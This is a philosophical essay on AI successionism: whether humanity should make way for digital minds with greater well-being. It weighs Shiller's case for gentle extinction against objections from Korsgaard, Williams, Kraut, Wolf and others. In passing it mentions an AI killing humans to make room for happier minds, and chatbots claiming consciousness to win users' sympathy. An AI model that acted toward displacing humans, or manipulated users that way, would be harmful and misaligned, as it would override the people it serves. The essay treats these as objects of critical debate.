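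If well-being means getting what one wants, the task might be easier still, because a designer could make a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. Many philosophers would deny that this is a good life. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could also surpass humans in knowledge, friendship and achievement. They find that most popular theories of well-being allow for super-beneficiaries in some way, so rejecting one theory doesn't remove the problem.

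*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* defines a super-beneficiary as an individual that gains more from resources than any human, and then lists fast reproduction among the ways to create one. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses two different things, because reproduction produces more individuals without making any of them gain more. The criticism is fair, and it matters morally because people may feel differently about giving way to one ecstatic mind than to a crowd of moderately happy ones. An impartial count treats the two cases alike if the total benefit is the same.

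The case for counting such minds at all rests on two principles of non-discrimination, which Shulman and Bostrom take from earlier work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one is made of silicon or came into existence in an unusual way. The principles are most persuasive for a close digital copy of a human mind. They don't determine what anyone owes to a mind unlike any human's, and the minds in the test case are probably of that kind.

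### The argument for replacement

The impartial count makes replacement look attractive if the numbers resemble those in C. The argument that humans should actually bring it about needs more steps:

1. The worth of a life depends on capacities, such as the capacity for joy or love, and not on species.
2. A successor could have these capacities to a greater degree than humans, and so have better lives.
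3. People should bring about the better world if the cost to themselves is fairly small.
4. So people should let such a successor replace humanity.

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives the most careful version. Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, so they can fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and appreciate a mathematical theorem. He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human vices. People grow old and sick and are often cruel to each other because natural selection shaped them for survival and reproduction, not for well-being, and designed minds need not inherit these flaws.

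The first premise is plausible, but it leaves open which capacities matter. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander considers consciousness, art and curiosity, and says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. He isn't sure they would be, since many copies of one system working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation. Someone who cares about individuality could therefore accept the first premise and still reject a hive mind as a successor, even a blissful one.

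The second premise is only that a successor *could* have better lives. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then treat this as support for whatever kind is likely to happen if nobody prevents it. The AI that companies build while racing each other might have none of the virtues Shiller imagines, in which case his argument would give no reason to step aside for it.

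Shiller supports the third premise with an argument from climate change. Most people think it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even though our choices determine who those generations will be. Because those particular people would not otherwise have existed, the wrong can't consist in making them worse off (the non-identity problem). So it must consist in choosing a world with less well-being over one with more. Shiller argues that it is then hard to see why people should avoid making the future worse but have no reason to make it better. He calls the duty to make it better the Future Beneficence Principle: people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice.

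Anyone who rejects the strict person-affecting view because of climate change will find Shiller's argument harder to reject, since it starts from the same judgement. They could still reply that each generation owes the next a decent world but doesn't owe the universe the best possible inhabitants. Shiller doubts that anyone can draw a line between these two duties.

The argument also has an unstated step between the third premise and the conclusion. A better successor could live alongside humans, so its good life is not in itself a reason for humans to disappear. Shiller supplies the missing reason by arguing that resources are scarce, and that the land, energy and raw materials that support humans could support more artificial creatures with better lives. This reason would not apply if resources were so plentiful that neither group got in the other's way.

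He has in mind a gentle extinction, in which nobody would be forced to do anything or encouraged to commit suicide. Each generation would have fewer children than the last, and the final humans would have one another and their "artificial progeny" for company. He leaves open whether humans are obliged to do this, calling it only "the good and decent thing" for the species to do. He wouldn't stop anyone from having natural children.

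These concessions make Shiller's proposal more humane, but they also expose a weakness. The Future Beneficence Principle applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small. Many people regard having children and expecting grandchildren as the most important part of their lives. If giving this up is a great loss, the principle may not apply. Shiller could answer that the loss is still small compared with an endless utopia. But then almost any sacrifice would count as small if the utopia were large enough.

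Shiller replies to three other objections. The first is that imperfections make life better, because people need obstacles to overcome. He agrees, but finds it very unlikely that humans have exactly the right amount of misery, and points out that designers could give artificial creatures whatever difficulties were good for them. The second is that people could improve themselves instead. He expects this to be harder than starting from scratch, and says that even perfected humans would need food and space. The third is that humans contribute to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans do, and that a small human population would be enough to preserve the species. With this last reply he comes close to giving up his conclusion, because humanity would not be extinct if some humans remained.

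A defence of humanity that relies on the benefits of human life can easily turn into an argument like Shiller's. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) describes a dispute between two philosophers. Kraut argued that humanity should continue indefinitely because future people would enjoy so many goods, and Murphy replied that this would justify human extinction if some other kind of descendant could enjoy even more. Lavazza and Vilaça hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should try to preserve them. They want artificial successors only as heirs, in case something like climate change or an incurable virus is about to wipe humans out. Panickssery also thinks a successor would be worth trying to build in that situation, so one can value a successor without preferring it to humanity.

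Faggella wants more than an emergency heir, but he doesn't judge a successor by its well-being alone. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) explains that Faggella talks about "potentia", which as far as Shapiro can tell means the spark of life, and that Faggella thinks humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to find this convincing but now rejects the conclusion. He still accepts that nothing in science or engineering requires humans to remain superior to machines. That supports only the second premise, because a machine's superiority at everything would not show that humans had a duty to make room for it.

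Potentia isn't the same as well-being, so the figure of 800,080 wouldn't be enough for Faggella to judge future C. He would need to know how much potentia the minds had, and it is unclear how anyone could measure that. In his description of the interview series that includes *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*, he presents the definition of a worthy successor as one of the hard questions he asks his guests.

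### Six billion people

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom imagines a choice between letting the current population live and instantly and painlessly killing it and replacing it with six billion new people, who are very similar but not the same individuals. He thinks everyone should strongly resist the replacement because it would mean six billion involuntary deaths. "Human beings are not disposable," he writes, and he objects to replacing the population with posthumans for the same reason.

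The impartial count makes it hard to explain what is wrong here. If the new people live as well and as long as the old ones would have, the totals are equal, and if they are slightly happier, the total goes up. So the case shows that one can't simply do whatever produces the highest total. The count could still be a good way to measure what a world is worth, because someone can count everyone's well-being equally and also accept a rule against killing people to raise the total.

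The case has much less force against Shiller, who wants nobody killed. If people freely chose to have fewer children until humanity died out, there would be no involuntary deaths to object to. Bostrom agrees with part of Shiller's argument. Later in his career he set future generations aside to study the interests of the living, but in the 2003 essay he writes that people may favour a posthuman future population over a human one if posthuman lives would be more worthwhile, whether or not anyone alive today becomes posthuman. His point about the six billion is an objection to replacing people who already exist, and it doesn't settle whether it matters who comes after them.

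### Sharing

Shulman and Bostrom look for an arrangement that would satisfy both sides by comparing three options: giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. The split is about 99.99% as good as possible for someone who wants the greatest total benefit. They suggest it may also be more than 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human perspective, because a civilisation of digital minds could be astronomically rich.

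How much well-being humans would get from a small share of the civilisation's resources depends on how rich it is. In future C, 0.01% of the minds' well-being is 80 billion units, or 10 for each person alive today. Humans would get less than that from 0.01% of the resources if they were less efficient than the minds at turning resources into well-being. But if the civilisation were a thousand times richer and humans were a tenth as efficient as the minds, the same share would give humans 8,000 billion units, more than they get in future A. Shiller's argument from scarce resources would then support at most a very small sacrifice.

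The bargain would be harder to keep. If a government paid humans and digital minds an equal basic income, the payment would fall below what a human needs to live as the minds multiplied. Basing payments on who benefits most would be no better for humans, since the money that kept one person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. If the minds could vote, they would soon have a huge majority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making most of the minds want to keep the bargain, and then ask whether it is acceptable to design someone's preferences so that they consent. Many people would object if parents did this to their children through genetic engineering.

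### AI heirs and transformed humans

Samuel defines AI successionists as people who think AI is humanity's rightful heir and that aligning it with human values may even be wrong. Torres quotes this definition in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) and objects that it describes only one of two groups. Successionists want to build new beings from scratch and let them take over. Many other people in Silicon Valley want humans to become posthuman by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres calls both outlooks pro-extinctionist because both could end with no biological humans left.

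The investor Peter Thiel seems closer to the second group. In a June 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes. He added that people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies (Torres, 2025, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*).

The human-benefit measure depends heavily on whether the heirs are new beings or transformed humans. Suppose 8 billion of the minds in future C are people alive today who have uploaded themselves, and each gains 80 units instead of 10. C's living-only total then rises from 80 billion to 640 billion, above B's 480 billion, so C is best for the living as well as on the impartial count. This result holds only if an upload is the same person as the original rather than a copy. The all-humans total is even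 less certain, because it depends on whether the uploads' digital descendants count as human.

The distinction also explains how Bostrom can hope for a posthuman future and still oppose replacement. Torres calls this combination the coexistence view, and argues that it is implausible because posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans, who would take up valuable resources. That prediction may be right, but someone can want coexistence and fail to get it. Torres admits that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is one of Torres's examples, would probably never say publicly that biological humans should die out. Calling such people pro-extinctionist implies that they want the outcome Torres expects, and they may not.

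### Why the idea spreads

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that few people believe humans should get out of AI's way, but that those who do are in positions of great influence, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Kulveit suggests why the belief might appeal to such people in particular. People who build advanced AI generally know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they find it painful to think of themselves as good while believing they may be helping to end the world. An ideology that treats the replacement of humans as a noble achievement removes this conflict by letting them see themselves as heroes.

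Kulveit adds other sources of discomfort, such as sadness about becoming obsolete, dread of a catastrophe and fear of ending up on the losing side of history. People try out combinations of existing ideas, and the combinations that relieve the discomfort are the ones that spread. He expects the pressure to be strongest among people closest to the technology. He also thinks chatbots may help spread the ideas, since chatbots that claim to be conscious can win users' sympathy and attention.

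Kulveit offers this as a theory and doesn't test it. He doesn't, for instance, compare builders with people in other jobs or ask successionists what they believed before they worked on AI. He considers successionism false and dangerous, but for most of the essay he deliberately ignores whether it is true. One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about how beliefs in AI doom spread.

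The commenter has a point, because a comforting belief can be true. A patient may believe her tumour is harmless because she can't bear the alternative, and the scan may show that she is right. If Kulveit's theory were correct, it would still mean that the popularity of successionism among AI researchers is weak evidence for it, since they would find it attractive whether or not it was true. But the theory doesn't affect whether Shiller's premises are true, and Shiller published them in a bioethics journal years before the present boom.

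Shiller similarly says that people resist his conclusion because they are attached to their own existence, and he compares this to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Natural selection would probably have made humans fond of their own kind whether or not they deserved it. So each side can explain why the other holds its belief, but neither explanation shows which belief is correct.

Some of the ideas Kulveit collects are arguments that one can judge on their merits. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children", and the AI researcher Richard Sutton has compared guiding AI to raising a child. Children do inherit the world, but parents usually want their children to have good lives, so the comparison supports caring about an AI's well-being, if it has any, more clearly than it supports handing over the planet. Other writers argue that the only real choice is whether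 to hasten the technology or wait for someone else to build it. If they are right, opposing replacement may be futile, but that would not make replacement good.

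## Whether anything is good from no one's point of view

A successionist can admit that replacement would be bad for humans and still insist that it would be better. They may be appealing to absolute good, the goodness that a thing is said to have without being good for anyone. If absolute good exists, humanity and its successor can be compared on a single scale, a comparison that Korsgaard's tethered value rules out.

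### The point of view of the universe

The best-known image for this kind of judgement is "the point of view of the Universe", from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907, first published in 1874), he held that the good of one individual matters no more from that point of view than the good of any other. He softened the phrase with an "if I may say so", but he thought the principle self-evident. He allowed an exception when favouring one individual is likely to produce more good. That exception could matter more than the principle itself if digital minds get far more well-being out of resources than humans do.

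Sidgwick asked whether morality should consider the happiness of all beings capable of pleasure and pain, or only that of humans. Like Bentham and Mill, he preferred to include all such beings, because this fitted better with a principle meant to be universal. His view would include digital minds if they can feel pleasure and pain.

The impartial count only produces totals, but Sidgwick adds that a rational being should aim at the good in general and not just at its own part of it. This doesn't require the universe to have a point of view. *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), a study of Sidgwick by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, takes up his view that ethical judgements are objective truths that people can know by reason. Sidgwick also argued that only states of consciousness have ultimate value, and concluded that pleasure is the only ultimate good. On this view, humans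 would know what to look for in the digital minds' civilisation. Its strange activity would matter only for how it felt to the minds, so nobody would need to understand the point of it.

### Two worlds nobody will see

Sidgwick thought that no one would find it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human could ever contemplate it. His former student G. E. Moore disagreed in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore asks the reader to imagine a world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and another as ugly as possible, just one heap of filth. Nobody can ever live in or see either world. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one. If he was right, a thing can be good even if nobody benefits from it, enjoys it or knows about it.

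He called this test for value the method of isolation. One imagines the thing existing entirely alone, so that its usefulness for anything else can't influence the judgment.

But a reader who pictures the two worlds is looking at them, so preferring the sunsets may show only which world the reader would rather see. A dung beetle might choose differently. Moore could reply that people can want a thing to exist while knowing that nobody will ever see it, as O'Neill's emotivist does with the rain forests. That would still show only that a human values the beautiful world, not that the world is good outright.

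Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, points out that Moore considered the value of unobserved beauty "so small as to be negligible". Suppose the digital minds feel nothing, but their activity covers whole planets with patterns more beautiful than any sunset. Moore could then credit their civilisation with a little value, though hardly enough to make up for the loss of humanity.

The method of isolation also requires people to have a clear idea of what they are isolating. Humans can imagine a sunset with nobody there, but they can't imagine the minds' activity. Moore held that people recognise what is good in itself by intuition and can give no further reasons for it. A human who had no intuition about the activity's value could not tell whether the activity was worthless or human intuition couldn't detect its value. So even if there is a true answer about how good the civilisation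 is, humans may struggle to find it.

### "My own good"

Moore also attacked the phrase "my own good" in arguing against the egoist, who thinks it rational for each person to seek only what is good for that person. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, sets out his argument and answers it. Moore denied that goodness is relative in the way height is, where someone can be tall relative to one person and short relative to another. Korsgaard compares the view he rejected to saying that the moon is made of rock relative to me and of green cheese relative to you. Moore thought that calling something good for a woman could mean only that it is a good thing and she has it, or that it is good that she has it.

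If Moore is right, "the minds' happiness is good for the minds" means either that their happiness is a good thing that they have, or that it is good that they have it. Either way, the goodness doesn't belong to them in particular, and humans have as much reason to want it as the minds do. A human who says "good for them, but what is that to us?" would contradict himself.

Korsgaard answers that a carrot is good for a rabbit because it meets the rabbit's needs. If carrots were simply good, and good for whoever had them, a carrot would be good for a cat too. Moore might say that the nourished rabbit is good, not the carrot. Korsgaard would then ask why it is good that the rabbit is nourished, and she thinks the natural answer is that this is good for the rabbit. Moore officially had no answer, because he held that such things are good for no further reason. Korsgaard's explanation also has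 to stop somewhere, at the creature's nature, but it does explain why a carrot is good for the rabbit and not for the cat.

Her other example is friendship, which is good for people but not for a solitary animal such as a tortoise. In a footnote she admits that an orphaned baby hippopotamus befriended a captive tortoise called Mzee, and that the two ate, swam and slept together. So people can be wrong about what is good for a creature even when its species is familiar. With digital minds, humans would have no earlier members of the species to learn from.

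### The test nobody set

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that the idea of absolute importance is left over from religion. Renaissance writers generally assumed that humans had a definite importance in the scheme of things. Some celebrated humans as the most perfect of creatures. Luther thought them wretchedly fallen, but he too believed that their condition was a central concern of God's, which Williams considers as absolute as importance can be.

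People who give up this belief often still assume a scale of cosmic importance and place humanity at the bottom. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell did this when he lamented the tininess of the Earth and the pitiless expanses of the universe. Williams calls this a muddle, because without a cosmic point of view there is no test of cosmic significance for humans to pass or fail.

If Williams is right, the fact that humans are a tiny part of the cosmos and a brief stage in evolution doesn't show that it matters little if they make way for something greater. People thinking about successors can easily assume otherwise, but this is as confused as arguing that AI must serve humans because they are the crown of creation. An AI civilisation that filled the galaxy would have no cosmic importance either.

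Williams uses the same argument against people who think that capacities such as self-awareness and rationality matter morally but being human doesn't. Asked why, they might say that people value these capacities, but people also value human beings. Or they might say that a world with such capacities is simply better. Williams thinks this appeals to absolute importance again, and flatters us by suggesting that our best qualities are "being cheered on by the universe". Shiller's argument for replacement starts from the premise that worth depends on capacities, so he would have to answer the same question. He could say that joy and suffering matter to whoever feels them, which doesn't appeal to the universe.

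Utilitarians often express that thought with an Ideal Observer, an imaginary figure who knows of all suffering and opposes all of it equally. Williams considers this figure a slimmed-down substitute for God. He adds that anyone who really took in all the suffering on Earth, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and, if they acted on it, would annihilate the planet. This conclusion depends on the observer registering only suffering. Sidgwick's point of view also takes in pleasure, and from it a civilisation of blissful minds would be worth keeping.

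Williams explains well why absolute importance seems natural to people who no longer believe in God, but he does less to show that it doesn't exist. He writes that "we can't get hold of that idea at all". Yet Moore thought he understood it without appealing to God, and people can keep a belief after losing their original reason for it.

### A view of everywhere

Kahane thinks that Williams misunderstands what a cosmic standpoint is. Taking one up means considering everything of value, wherever it is, and asking how much attention a thing deserves among all the rest. Kahane calls this "a view of everywhere". It doesn't require a position on where value comes from. Someone who thinks that value depends on human attitudes can still ask what matters on the largest scale, just as someone who thinks that mathematics is a human invention can still calculate the age of the universe.

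He also distinguishes a thing's value from its significance, which is how much attention it merits given what else is in view. A stain on a suit may be worth worrying about on an ordinary evening but not at the scene of a terrible accident, even though the stain is no smaller there. Similarly, an incident that fills pages of the *Didcot Gazette* might not be mentioned in the annals of England.

Kahane argues that the size of the universe doesn't affect how significant we are, even though thinking about it makes people feel insignificant. Pain is just as bad in a vast universe as in a tiny one, and almost all of that vastness is empty space, which doesn't compete for attention. He reasons that humans and other sentient creatures have value, and that if there is no life beyond Earth, nothing else does, so these creatures are all that matters in the universe. To give humans a special place among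 them, he needs the further premise that human intelligence brings a distinctive kind of value, which he says most people accept.

Moore's view that beauty has value even when no one sees it could undermine this argument. If the Grand Canyon has value apart from anyone's experience of it, so do trillions of canyons on other planets, and together they might outweigh everything on Earth. Kahane finds it absurd that anyone should feel insignificant because there are so many canyons. He thinks one must either deny that canyons have such value or hold that no amount of it could outweigh the value of sentient lives. If the digital minds feel nothing, the same reply applies to them, and their civilisation would not matter more than one human village even if it spread across a thousand galaxies.

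If humanity is alone now, digital minds that do feel would end its solitude. In future A of the earlier example, humans have all of the well-being counted. In future B, which they share with digital minds, they have only about 3% of the well-being, but the average human is better off than in A. By Kahane's reasoning, humans would be less significant in B, even though their lives would be more valuable to them. Few people would refuse a better life to protect their share of the total well-being, so it is doubtful that significance in this sense is worth protecting.

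Kahane thinks it is good for the cosmos that beings like us exist, but grants that it isn't especially important for them to be human. Humans are hard to replace now only because, as far as anyone knows, there is nobody else. This supports part of what Musk reportedly told Page, because human consciousness may be the only consciousness in the universe. But it gives no reason to prefer human consciousness to a machine's. It does give a strong reason to find out whether the machines are conscious before relying on them to succeed us.

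### Whether absolute good explains anything

Unlike Geach, Richard Kraut doesn't think it an abuse of language to call something simply good, as Arpaly (2013) explains in a review of his *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011). Kraut compares absolute goodness to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Chemists abandoned phlogiston because they could explain fire without it. Kraut thinks absolute goodness is likewise unnecessary, because being good for someone or good of its kind explains all the reasons people have.

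Someone who eats ice cream for the pleasure has a reason to eat it. Saying that the pleasure is also good outright doesn't give them another reason. Pain is bad for the person in pain, and that is reason enough to relieve it. Kraut calls the supposed extra goodness or badness "the problem of double value". By his reasoning, the digital minds' bliss would be good for them, and saying that it also made the universe better would add nothing.

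This is convincing for minds that already exist. But successionists want a reason to create minds, and before those minds exist, there is nobody for whom the bliss would be good. Absolute goodness might be a useful concept here after all. Arpaly suggests that Kraut could call one state of affairs better than another if there are overwhelming reasons to bring it about. That is consistent with Kraut's view, but it leaves open what the reasons for creating the minds would be. A critic of successionism can say there are none, and Kraut's argument doesn't refute this.

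Kraut also objects to absolute goodness on ethical grounds. He imagines a mother who believes that mathematical knowledge is good, period, though not good for anyone. She teaches her talented son mathematics without ever considering whether it will be good for him or anyone else, and Kraut finds her chilly. A successionist who wanted to fill the cosmos with consciousness without asking whether this was good for the beings who would have it would be chilly in the same way.

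Arpaly doubts that the example shows much about absolute goodness. People expect parents to be devoted to their own children, and the mother seems less chilly if one thinks of her simply as someone who proves theorems. Orsi also argues, in *How to Be a Friend of Absolute Goodness* (2013), that acting for the sake of absolute value need not be depersonalising. The successionist might want the minds to exist because their existence would be good outright, and then care about each of them.

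Giving up absolute goodness doesn't secure humanity's place either. Kraut denies that even persons have absolute value. He thinks killing a person is worse than killing a mouse because a person's life is richer, so the person has more to lose. If digital minds' lives are far richer than human lives, a digital mind would lose more by dying than a human would. Arpaly isn't sure that the principle extends to harms other than death. If her cat is so disadvantaged by being a cat, she asks, wouldn't taking away its toy be worse than stealing her fifth copy of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*? Humans living beside much richer minds could likewise argue that taking what they had left would be worse than taking something from those minds.

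### Good for nothing

In *Good-for-nothings* (2010), an address to the American Philosophical Association, Susan Wolf argues that some things are good without benefiting anyone. Her main example is Gerrit Dou, a seventeenth-century Dutch painter whose work she loves. There are more fine paintings than anybody has time to see. If Dou had become a chemist, collectors would have bought other Dutch masters and been just as pleased, and Dou might have been as happy in his laboratory. Perhaps nobody would have been worse off, but Wolf thinks it would still have been a great shame.

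In *On Susan Wolf's "Good-For-Nothings"*, Bramble calls this the Superfluity Argument and rejects it, along with two others he finds in her address. His own reasons aside, the argument is weaker than it looks. A man who saves a drowning child does the child good even if somebody else would have jumped in a moment later. Wolf accepts this, and also that Dou's paintings benefit their viewers in the same ordinary sense. So the example shows that the paintings were not needed, but it doesn't show that their goodness has nothing to do with benefit.

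Wolf has a better argument about the order of explanation. More people enjoy *The Da Vinci Code* than *Middlemarch*, and they probably enjoy it more. Someone who thinks *Middlemarch* does its readers more good has to point to its insight into society or the depth of its characters, which are the things that make it a good novel. Wolf concludes that reading it benefits people because it is good, not the other way around.

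Korsgaard could answer that insight is good for creatures with minds like ours in the way that carrots are good for rabbits, so its value is still explained by its benefit to the reader. Wolf might reply that this doesn't distinguish insight from gossip, which many human minds also enjoy. She admits that she can't say what is so good about beauty or knowledge if it isn't the benefit to us, but she regards this as an open question rather than a reason to give up the view.

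She also disagrees with Moore. She thinks that paintings and books would be worthless if nobody who could appreciate them would ever exist again. If we imagine that human life has ended, she thinks the loss of the Louvre would give us nothing more to regret. On her view, then, the contents of the Louvre would still be worth keeping in the test case only if the digital minds could appreciate them.

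The minds' activity might be valuable in the way that Wolf thinks art is. Humans trying to assess it would probably ask how it benefits the minds, but Wolf would say that its value does not come from that benefit. The activity might be excellent, and the minds fortunate to take part in it. Humans have no way to check this because they cannot understand the activity, just as someone who cannot read *Middlemarch* cannot see its excellence.

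If the minds feel nothing, their activity probably has no value on Wolf's account, because she connects the value of art with experiences such as insight and joy. Sidgwick and Korsgaard would also find nothing good in such a civilisation, and Moore would find very little. People who disagree about absolute good can therefore agree that replacing humanity with unfeeling machines would be a disaster. Their disagreement matters much more if the minds are happy.

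### Whether the minds' good gives humans a reason

If everything good is good for someone, the happiness of digital minds is good for those minds, and a human might wonder why anyone else should care. Korsgaard's reasoning about animals gives humans a reason to care if it extends to digital minds. A passage from *Fellow Creatures*, quoted in a reader's comment under *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*, suggests that it does. In that passage, she writes that a conscious machine would be an animal by her definition if its good and bad experiences guided it in pursuing its own functional good.

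Korsgaard still has a use for the phrase "just-plain-good". People call an end just-plain-good when they decide that it is worth pursuing, at least if they can pursue it by acting rightly. Not everything that is good for someone is just-plain-good in this sense. A steely heart is good for a man who hopes to earn his living as an assassin, but nobody has to help him develop one. Ordinarily, though, people have moral reasons to promote the good of other people, and Korsgaard thinks they have moral reasons to promote the good of other animals too.

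Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, explains the basis for Korsgaard's claim that people already treat their own good as absolutely valuable. People expect others not to interfere with their goals without an important reason, and even to help if the need arises. Korsgaard thinks they must treat other creatures' good the same way, but this doesn't require them to care about it as much as about their own.

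The argument applies to people who object to being replaced. They expect the builders of AI, and perhaps the AI itself, to treat human lives as a reason to stop. If they expect that of a digital mind, they can't consistently treat the mind's own life as no reason for anything. They could avoid this inconsistency by dropping the expectation and saying only that humans will fight for themselves, but then they couldn't complain that the minds had wronged them.

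Korsgaard allows only limited reasons, because she denies that the good of different creatures can be added up. Suppose that Adam and Bella each have 6 units of pleasure, and that moving some chocolate from Adam to Bella would leave him with 5 and her with 9, raising the total from 12 to 14. For Korsgaard, the change is better for Bella and worse for Adam, and there is no Adam-plus-Bella for whom it is better. By the same reasoning, the total of 800,080 billion units in future C is not good for anybody, because nobody has them all. In *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard* she says that for utilitarians, people and animals are "just the place where the valuable things happen".

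Kahane writes that cosmic significance is compatible with the view that things are good only for sentient beings, since one could still compare the overall difference that things make. Korsgaard would accept comparing how much good things do for different individuals, but not adding that good together. She thinks that saving one person's life does more good for that person than a piece of chocolate does for another, and that one should save the life even if the alternative is giving chocolate to thousands. Her objection doesn't affect Kahane's claim about a universe with no other life, which requires no adding because, if only creatures on Earth can suffer, there is no suffering elsewhere to consider.

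Korsgaard agrees with the philosopher John Taurek that there is no general duty to save the larger number. Taurek would toss a coin between saving one stranger and saving five others, to give all six an equal chance. Refusing to add up interests across individuals keeps a few humans from being outweighed by trillions of ecstatic minds. But it also means that a rescuer who could save either one digital mind or every human being would have no duty to choose the humans just because there are more of them. Many people who object to the impartial count will find this implication even worse.

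In her manuscript, Korsgaard also discusses creatures who don't exist yet. She compares a world where the population suits the resources and people live decently with an overcrowded, polluted one where completely different people fight to survive. She argues that if both worlds are merely imaginary, neither is better, because there is nobody for whom it would be better. But someone who was going to create one of them would have a duty to make it as good as possible for "whoever gets created". The creator would owe this duty to them as the world's inhabitants, whoever they turn out to be, and Korsgaard thinks this also resolves the non-identity problem.

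So if people build minds that can feel, they owe those minds as good a life as they can give them. It doesn't follow that they should build any. If they build none, there is no one to owe that life to, and no one is wronged if the planet is empty.

Her objection to replacing wild animals with gentler ones also applies to replacing whole worlds. If a creator destroyed the overcrowded world to make room for the decent one, many individuals would die early, and the greater happiness of the new inhabitants would be "neither here nor there". This is a strong objection to an AI killing humans to make room for happier minds.

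It is less clear that it works against Shiller's gentle extinction, in which nobody would die early. Korsgaard says that people alive today have duties to the planet's future inhabitants, whoever they might be, and Shiller could say that those inhabitants will be better off if they are artificial. Korsgaard could reply that the duty concerns how to treat the next inhabitants and doesn't require people to choose the kind that is easiest to make happy. Parents owe their child a good start in life, whoever that child turns out to be, but few people think this obliges them to adopt a more cheerful child instead of having their own.

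## Siding with humanity

Parents who have their own child instead of adopting a more cheerful one do so because they want their own, not because they think theirs will be better. In the second half of *The Human Prejudice*, Williams argues that people may favour humanity in a similar way. He denies that anything has cosmic importance, but he thinks it is enough that human beings can be important to us. If he is right, someone could oppose humanity's replacement without first showing that humans are worth more than their successor.

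### "It's a human being"

When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send all the help they can without first asking how intelligent the people inside are or whether they can plan for the future. Williams thinks that in ordinary moral life, "it's a human being" is a reason to act without any further fact to support it.

Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism and sexism, but Williams thinks people justify these attitudes differently. Racists seldom gave a person's race as their whole reason. At first they discriminated and felt no need to explain. When they later had to justify themselves, they made claims about intelligence or moral weakness, which sounded relevant but were false and helped sustain the discrimination. People who favour humans openly give being human as their reason, as when they speak of human rights.

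Pointing to special human abilities wouldn't do much to justify favoring humans anyway. Humans have languages, literature and technology, but it is hard to see what these have to do with eating pigs and not people. Williams also doesn't think that a farmer who sprays his crops must believe the world is better off with humans than with insects, whose variety Williams considers one of the marvels of evolution.

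Williams admits that none of this proves that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. A critic could say that people who can't name their reasons must be deeply prejudiced. Williams also notes that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves but other animals never will, so the only question about other animals is how humans should treat them. A white man who thought the only question about black people was how white people should treat them would already be prejudiced. A superintelligent AI would differ from other animals because it could ask humans to justify themselves and might judge their answers better than they could.

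The bioethicist Julian Savulescu attacked Williams's argument in an essay subtitled *What Do We Owe the Gods?* Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes the essay extensively and defends Williams. Savulescu is a personist, meaning he thinks that being a person, with capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, is what matters morally, whatever one's species. He regards the difference between racism and favouring humans as an accident, because racists could have treated race as a reason that needed no support, and people who favour humans could have made up bad justifications about souls.

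Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and never said they had to work that way. This is fair to Williams, but it makes the comparison less useful to him. A racist who dropped the false claims about intelligence and just said "he's one of us" would reason the same way as someone who favours humans, and would still be wrong. So the difference in structure can't be what makes one attitude acceptable and the other not.

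Savulescu also changes the example of the fire so that the humans in the building are permanently unconscious. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) repeat this version in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, and think far fewer people would feel that it called for an all-out rescue. This suggests that the humans in the original case mattered because they were persons. Savulescu adds that doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of some patients with severe brain damage, and infers that we do not value those patients' lives.

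Grau doubts that disconnecting a tube shows this, and he points to practices that suggest the opposite. One example, from the philosopher Cora Diamond, is that people don't eat their dead, although a corpse has no awareness or rationality. Another, from Elizabeth Anderson, is that people think a child has a right to learn a language but don't think even the cleverest chimpanzee does. These examples show that people care about humanity in ways that personhood doesn't explain, but not that being human matters as much as being a person. The changed fire suggests that it often matters less.

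Savulescu most often objects that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on who can interbreed or on the structure of chromosomes. He imagines people discovering that half of the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. They probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he concludes that species doesn't matter to them. Grau agrees about the reaction but thinks it shows only that the scientific notion of species doesn't matter. "Human being", in the sense Williams needs, is an everyday idea much older than genetics, and it would include the silicon neighbours. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau reports that Patrone too denies that Williams had a purely biological concept in mind.

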